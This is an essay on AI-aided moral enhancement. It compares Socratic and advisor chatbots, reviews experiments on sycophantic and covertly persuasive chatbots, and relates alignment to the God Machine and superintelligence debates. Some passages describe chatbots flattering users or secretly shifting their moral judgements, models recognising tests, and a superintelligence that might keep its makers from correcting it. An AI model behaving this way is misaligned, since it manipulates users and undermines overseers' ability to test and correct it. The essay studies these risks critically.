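In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, a system built around dialogue. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes the assistant as supplying facts, asking users to clarify their concepts, and pointing out contradictions and biases. It does not work from a fixed set of values, whether the user's or an expert's, and it gives advice only on how to carry out a decision the user has made.

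Imagine a woman who has £500 to give away. She believes every life counts equally, and she is inclined to give the money to a hospice in her town.

An artificial moral advisor would look up what different charities achieve with £500 and rank them by the criterion of equal concern for every life. It might put a malaria charity first and the hospice much lower. It might also tell her that her principle requires giving far more than £500. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a similar case, in which the advisor tells someone with utilitarian aims to give most of their income to charity, and they expect this to prompt reflection. The user might agree to give a third of their income instead of half, or might decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Advice can therefore lead people to lower their standards as well as raise them.

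A Socratic assistant would ask the woman why she chose the hospice, why it matters that the patients live nearby if every life counts equally, and what evidence she has about what her money will do. She might switch to the malaria charity, or she might realize that she believes in special duties to neighbours and keep to her plan. The conversation would take longer and might not end in a decision, but she would understand her reasons better and could apply them next time without the software.

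### Better judgement without stronger altruism

With either system, the woman could reach an excellent decision and still spend the £500 on a coat. Landes and colleagues also describe this failing, in which people know they should give away their spare money but keep spending it on frivolous things.

A selfish user poses a more basic problem. If a man tells the artificial moral advisor that he cares only about his own comfort, it will help him pursue that aim more efficiently. Filters against killing and stealing won't stop him from keeping all his money. Giubilini and Savulescu take seriously the objection that their advisor would not improve people who lack a basic commitment to morality. Stricter filters could rule out selfish aims, but then the system would no longer serve the user's own values, which is a large part of its appeal. Socratic questions might unsettle him, but a consistent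 egoist can answer them without contradicting himself.

This limits how far such systems can solve the problem Persson describes, because he argues that people's altruism is too weak and their judgement too narrow. He and Savulescu define moral enhancement in terms of motives, so software that only supplies information does not qualify. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves call emotions the indispensable link between moral judgement and moral action. They suggest adding sensors that would warn users when, for example, low blood sugar might make them aggressive. Such a warning helps only people who want to control their temper. They also mention neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by monitoring it, but they admit that this research is at an early stage.

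Liu and colleagues doubt that people would accept unwelcome moral advice from a machine. People tend to accept information that fits their politics and attack information that does not, and they would probably treat the machine's advice the same way. If the system learned from their reactions, it might stop giving advice they disliked and become "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

Still, some of the failings that trouble Persson and Savulescu are partly failings of judgement. Sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of sufferers, but software can account for that number, and it can also add up the damage from many small acts. People who already care a little about strangers could then help them more effectively, and the woman with £500 might save more lives without becoming any kinder. But these calculations would not make people willing to make larger sacrifices.

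### Deference and moral skill

Landes and colleagues fear that advice could weaken people's moral abilities. They distinguish deferring to an authority from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points to the window and she looks, she learns it for herself. An "authority machine" tells its users what to do, while an "inspiration machine" helps them to work it out. Landes and colleagues classify the 2017 advisor as an authority machine, and the Socratic assistant and iSAGE, which one of them helped to design, as inspiration machines.

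They give several reasons to avoid moral deference. People who know only that an act is wrong, but not why, may fail to recognize a similar wrong in a new situation. People also owe it to their community to use their own judgement, because the authorities may be mistaken. And good character takes practice, so people who hand their decisions to a machine may become like drivers who never learn the way because they always follow a navigation app. Without the machine, they would be no better morally than before.

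The comparison with navigation is plausible, but Landes and colleagues offer no measurements of moral skill to support it. The comparison also suggests a benefit of following advice, since drivers who follow the app usually arrive. A child protected from malaria benefits whether or not the donor understood the argument for giving. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, reliable conduct may matter more than the skill behind it. It is also unclear whether inspiration strengthens motives. Landes and colleagues expect better understanding to strengthen them indirectly, but many people already understand what they ought to do and don't do it.

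Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, replies that advice might even improve moral skill. Seeing what a value requires in practice helps people understand it and may lead them to revise it. Berber assesses three kinds of design by whether they would improve conduct, preserve autonomy and avoid eroding people's natural moral skills. The most radical kind would leave moral decisions entirely to an AI and have people carry them out.

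| Design | Effect on conduct | Autonomy | Moral skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides and people obey | Fast and large, if the AI judges better than people do | Little beyond freedom from coercion | Decline through lack of practice |
| AI advises from the user's values | Greater consistency, but no improvement if the values are bad | Full | Could grow or decline |
| AI questions the user | Slow and uncertain | Full | Likely to grow |

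Every design has drawbacks. Berber sees the questioning systems as an advanced form of moral education that would require the same time and persistence from users. That is awkward for anyone who accepts Persson and Savulescu's argument, because they looked beyond moral education on the grounds that it is slow. Berber recommends developing several tools for different needs. Someone with settled convictions about animals might want practical advice, while someone with doubts might prefer questions. This recommendation is sensible, but Berber also assumes that precise advice based on users' values would certainly change their behaviour. The evidence so far gives reason to doubt that.

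### Experiments with chatbots

Berber knew of no tool built for moral enhancement. Researchers have instead studied general chatbots, or chatbots instructed to flatter or persuade. In two studies from 2026, chatbots changed people's judgements or intentions. A third found no effect on how much people chose to give to charity. None of the three measured lasting moral improvement.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice about a real donation. Some of the 572 participants served as advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human advisor and some with nobody.

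Participants donated an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, and further analysis gave weak to moderate evidence of no real difference. Yet participants rated the chatbot as much more rational (*d* = 0.98) and trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) than the human advisors.

The chatbot's suggestions may help to explain the result. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. The study tested a single decision and the chatbot had no instructions to encourage generosity, so a purpose-built advisor might do better.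 But these results fit Liu and colleagues' fear that a machine will adapt its advice to what people already want.

Flattery can also make people less willing to put things right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. One version readily endorsed the user's actions, and the other did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for instance by apologizing (0.22 to 0.75).

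The effects were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a conflict. Flattery lowered willingness to make amends by 1.34 points in one and 1.04 in the other. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests this may be because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

These experiments measured people's intentions right after they read or discussed advice, not whether they actually apologized. They also compared flattering replies with more critical ones, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. That would strengthen the case for a Socratic assistant. However, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that wants loyal customers has little reason to offer a more critical one.

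Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can change people's moral judgements for some time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

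Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. In the strictness condition, which had only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of the neutral scenarios hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

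The persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on this drift because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out, but the sample is small and they did not measure behaviour. If the effect is real, a short conversation can shift a moral judgement for at least two weeks in whichever direction the chatbot is instructed to push it. Nothing in the method ensures that the new judgement is better than the old one.

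## Aligning humans and aligning AI systems

A chatbot can push people's moral judgements in whatever direction its instructions set, so the goals its makers give it matter a great deal. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the intended goals or values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) divide it into a normative problem (which values the systems should act on) and a technical problem (how to make sure they do). Moral enhancement divides in the same way, into choosing which motives to strengthen and working out how to strengthen them. Persson does not appear to have written at length about AI alignment, so the comparisons below are inferences from his work with Savulescu, except where a named author draws them.

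An AI system can obey its user's intentions without acting on good values. If a user wants to make a virus more lethal, an obedient system will help, giving more power to people whose motives Persson and Savulescu distrust. A system with good values would refuse, but everyone would then depend on its values being right. Dale and Saad think the right alignment target may depend on the context. It may be acceptable for a personal assistant that can affect only its user to follow that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not serve one person's whims.

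Moral enhancement and AI alignment both deal with powerful agents whose motives came from a process that did not aim at good conduct on a global scale. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes in small groups. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and people often prefer flattery. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) points out that even when developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that merely correlated with it during training. The comparison is limited, however, because evolution had no aim, while developers try to produce good conduct and can change their methods when they fail.

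### How the two projects differ

Persson and Savulescu have chosen altruism and a sense of justice as the targets of moral enhancement. AI developers have a wider choice. They could align a system with what people want, what people would want if they were fully informed, whatever a referendum selected, or a moral standard such as benefiting all sentient beings. Dale and Saad observe that preferences are the easiest of these to measure, but that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too. A moral standard has a better claim to be right, but it is much harder to express in a form a machine can use. In practice, a few companies choose for everyone who uses their models, whereas people could at least decline a voluntary moral enhancement drug.

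Developers have far better access to an AI model than doctors have to a brain. They can copy the model, read every number in it and change any of them. Drugs are less precise. Persson and Savulescu report in their 2013 article that Harris doubted any treatment could target "aversions to the wicked rather than the good", and feared that a biological remedy for racism might also weaken family ties. But being able to read the numbers in a model doesn't mean understanding what they do. People at least share a psychology, which helps them interpret one another's reasons.

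Testing should also be easier with AI, because developers can put the same model through thousands of situations, including simulated disasters, whereas nobody can rerun a person's life with and without a drug. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Some models' outputs have included suspicions that they were being tested. This doesn't show that the suspicion improved their behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. People also behave better when they think someone is watching. The methylphenidate study addressed this by using private die rolls, which work only if participants believe that nobody can see them.

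Most drugs wear off, but a genetic change might last for life. A company can quickly replace a faulty model on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Consent raises different problems in the two cases. An adult can refuse a drug, but an AI system cannot consent to its first training, because that training gives it its values. In this respect it resembles a child whose parents chose a genetic enhancement before birth. Dale and Saad note that if some AI systems have moral status, aligning them might violate their rights, and people might owe them some say in their own values. They add that it may be wise to give AI systems some control of their values even if they lack moral status, to encourage cooperation. Persson and Savulescu are prepared to limit people's freedom to protect potential victims, and that reason would apply at least as strongly to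 a machine that could cause a catastrophe.

Alignment can also take effect much faster than moral enhancement. A drug would have to reach people one by one, but a company can change a widely used model in a single update, and Laukkonen and colleagues put the number of monthly users of standalone AI systems at over a billion. But a mistake would spread just as fast, and every copy of the model would share it. Human moral faults, by contrast, vary from person to person, which gives better people some chance of restraining worse ones.

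### Evolved values as a target for AI

Dale and Saad argue that the evolutionary origin of human values is a problem for alignment. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has any good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments similarly hold that moral values lack justification because they were shaped by natural selection, which favoured what helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was right.

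If such an argument succeeds, a system trained to want what humans want will inherit values that nobody has good reason to trust. In the most ambitious version, human values are mistaken beyond repair. Developers could not then avoid this problem by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, because their judgement that this is the right instruction would come from the same suspect source. Even an unsound argument of this kind could cause trouble if it led an AI system to change its values.

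Dale and Saad consider the arguments that challenge all moral values the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. Narrower arguments challenge particular values, such as egoism or favouring humans over other animals. Developers can respond to these by correcting the doubtful values, relying on other values, or keeping the system away from decisions that depend on the doubtful ones.

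Persson and Savulescu need an evolutionary argument that discredits only some values. They use evolution to explain why people neglect strangers and future generations, but they judge this neglect by standards of altruism and justice, which a successful argument against all values would also discredit. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. If they are right, Persson and Savulescu can keep their standards, and developers have a reason not to copy human preferences unchanged, because a system that learned its values from those preferences would probably neglect strangers too.

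### AI that supports flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call most existing work "negative alignment" because it aims to prevent harm. They report that models now reject more than 97 per cent of harmful requests, while the first language models rejected almost none. But a system can avoid every listed harm and still flatter or distract its users. Under "positive alignment", AI systems would remain safe and also support human and ecological flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

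Laukkonen and colleagues draw an analogy with positive psychology, which studies wellbeing rather than illness but has also been found to help reduce psychiatric symptoms. They hope that training a model towards good conduct will likewise steer it away from flattery, so that developers need not correct faults one by one. This hypothesis is reasonable to test, but the success of a therapy is weak evidence about how models learn.

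A system that supported good character would be practicing a kind of moral enhancement. Laukkonen and colleagues see the danger of paternalism and want users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means. Someone could, for instance, authorize a system to hold them to their long-term goals. Selfish users pose the same problem here as they do for artificial moral advisors, because a person's idea of a good life may leave out distant strangers, who have no say in it. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that aligning humans with one another remains unsolved. Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than benefiting also gives developers a reason to put preventing harm first, and Laukkonen and colleagues do present their proposal as an addition to safety work.

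### Flawed people as designers

In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson argues that the moral defects Persson and Savulescu see in people would undermine the remedy they propose. A worldwide programme of moral bioenhancement would need principles to govern it and an institution to run it. If people write the principles before anyone is enhanced, their moral defects will shape what they write, but if they start enhancing people first, a morally defective institution will have to supervise the work. Persson and Savulescu could deny that people are so defective, but that would remove the need for enhancement.

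The objection also applies to AI. The people who write a model's guidelines, rate its answers and decide when to release it are as partial and short-sighted as everyone else, and they work under competitive pressure.

In their 2016 article, Persson and Savulescu hold that weak-willed people lack motivation, not moral knowledge. One reply is therefore that such people are competent to choose a treatment. A reader commenting on Andersson's post compares them to smokers who buy nicotine patches because they want to stop. Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, points out that parents and teachers are also flawed, so Andersson's reasoning would rule out moral education. Schaefer suggests that people judge well most of the time but occasionally fail catastrophically. They could then use their good judgement to design modest enhancements, which might shift people's inclinations by a few percentage points.

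Andersson answers that a racist is probably racist most of the time and acts on racist judgements, so stronger motivation could make things worse. That is a good reason not to strengthen motivation indiscriminately, but it does not make improvement impossible. People have different faults and can criticize one another, and flawed people abolished slavery.

Gradual improvement therefore breaks the circle for human beings, but Persson and Savulescu turned to biomedicine because they thought gradual methods too slow. Small changes in motivation would also hardly reduce the danger from Bostrom's lone attackers. With AI, gradual improvement works as long as people can detect errors and undo them. Developers learn from one model how to correct the next. But models that recognize when they are being tested make errors harder to detect, competition leaves less time for correction, and a system much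 cleverer than its makers might prevent them from undoing a mistake.

### The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

Persson and Savulescu's best-known thought experiment brings the two projects together, because in it a computer controls human conduct. Their God Machine works as follows:

1. It monitors the mental states of every person, and can alter them within nanoseconds.
2. It leaves alone all good decisions, and lesser wrongs such as petty theft.
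3. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, it makes that person think better of it or forget the whole idea.
4. The person carries on without noticing the intervention.

The machine would not count as moral enhancement by Persson and Savulescu's definition, since it takes away an ability instead of strengthening a motive. They also doubt that anyone will build it. But it would stop the few people determined to cause mass destruction whom moral enhancement would probably miss. It would do much less about climate change, because hardly any of the individual decisions behind it are atrocities.

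In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) objects that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, and that the machine removes this choice. Persson and Savulescu reply with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone who wants to stay in a room, and does not know that the door is locked, stays freely. In the same way, people who decide against murder for their own reasons deserve full credit, even if the machine would have stopped them from deciding otherwise. Harris answers that people can lose a freedom without trying to use it. If the authorities secretly cancel a woman's passport, she has lost something even if she never travels. A seriously ill man who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case he needs it has also lost something if someone replaces the painkillers with sugar pills.

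Frankfurt's argument is about whether people deserve credit for their choices, while Harris's examples are about whether an unused option has value. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) finds a related ambiguity in Harris's earlier work, which connects the freedom to do wrong with both autonomy and virtue. Harris is right that an unused option can be valuable, but its value depends on what the option is. Being able to travel is valuable, but it is hard to see what anyone would lose by being unable to torture a child.

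Persson and Savulescu support this point by quoting Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who refuses to accept that a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. They argue that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, and that the harm to victims of atrocities far outweighs any value in the freedom to commit them. David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, similarly warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour matters however free it is.

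Rakić and Ćirković call the device a "police machine". They point out that the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam leaves people free to sin. They argue that even an elected government running the machine would be prescribing what people may will, which threatens freedom of thought. Persson and Savulescu had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison two months earlier, in their reply to Harris. They think a God who could prevent the torture of children but allows it is harder to trust than a machine that stops it.

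Their defence is weaker on control. They suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would remain forbidden permanently, and the machine would stop assembly members from voting to allow them. In 2024 the same two philosophers warned that locking in values could preserve moral errors. A ban on torture is about the safest value to lock in, but somebody would still have to define "innocent", and the machine would have to apply that definition to everyone.

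Harris doubts that the machine would keep to its makers' programme. A machine able to draw such distinctions would have to think for itself, and it might conclude that sight leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be blind. Harris is describing an alignment problem, though he does not call it one. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the machine might malfunction but answer that God might be no more reliable, which is not a reason to trust the machine.

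### Domination by a friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the God Machine even if it works perfectly. In *Better living through chemistry* (2014), he relies on Philip Pettit's theory that freedom is the absence of domination. On this view, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. People living under the God Machine would be unfree in the same sense.

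In 2023 Sparrow extended the argument to a superintelligent AI that was friendly to humanity. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out the reasoning and replies to it. Interference counts as arbitrary if the people affected cannot control it. A friendly superintelligence might consult people before it acted, but they would lack the ultimate check that citizens have on a government, because they could not overthrow a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Sparrow concludes that people should not want such a machine to exist.

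Luck replies that the same reasoning would count against the existence of a perfectly good God. Luck also imagines a future in which technology has made humanity so decadent that it plans to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. A superintelligence would step in only if it could act against human interests. Luck thinks this would be clearly better than letting the destruction happen, and infers that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving room for rightful interference. Parents have a comparable power over their children, but Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold it.

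Luck's example shows that domination could be worth accepting if the machine judged well, but it assumes that the machine does. Real people would have to establish this beforehand, using tests that the machine might recognize as tests. If they got it wrong, they could correct the mistake by overruling the machine. That is a strong reason to keep the power to overrule it, even for someone who rejects Pettit's theory of freedom and agrees with Persson and Savulescu that nobody needs the freedom to commit atrocities.
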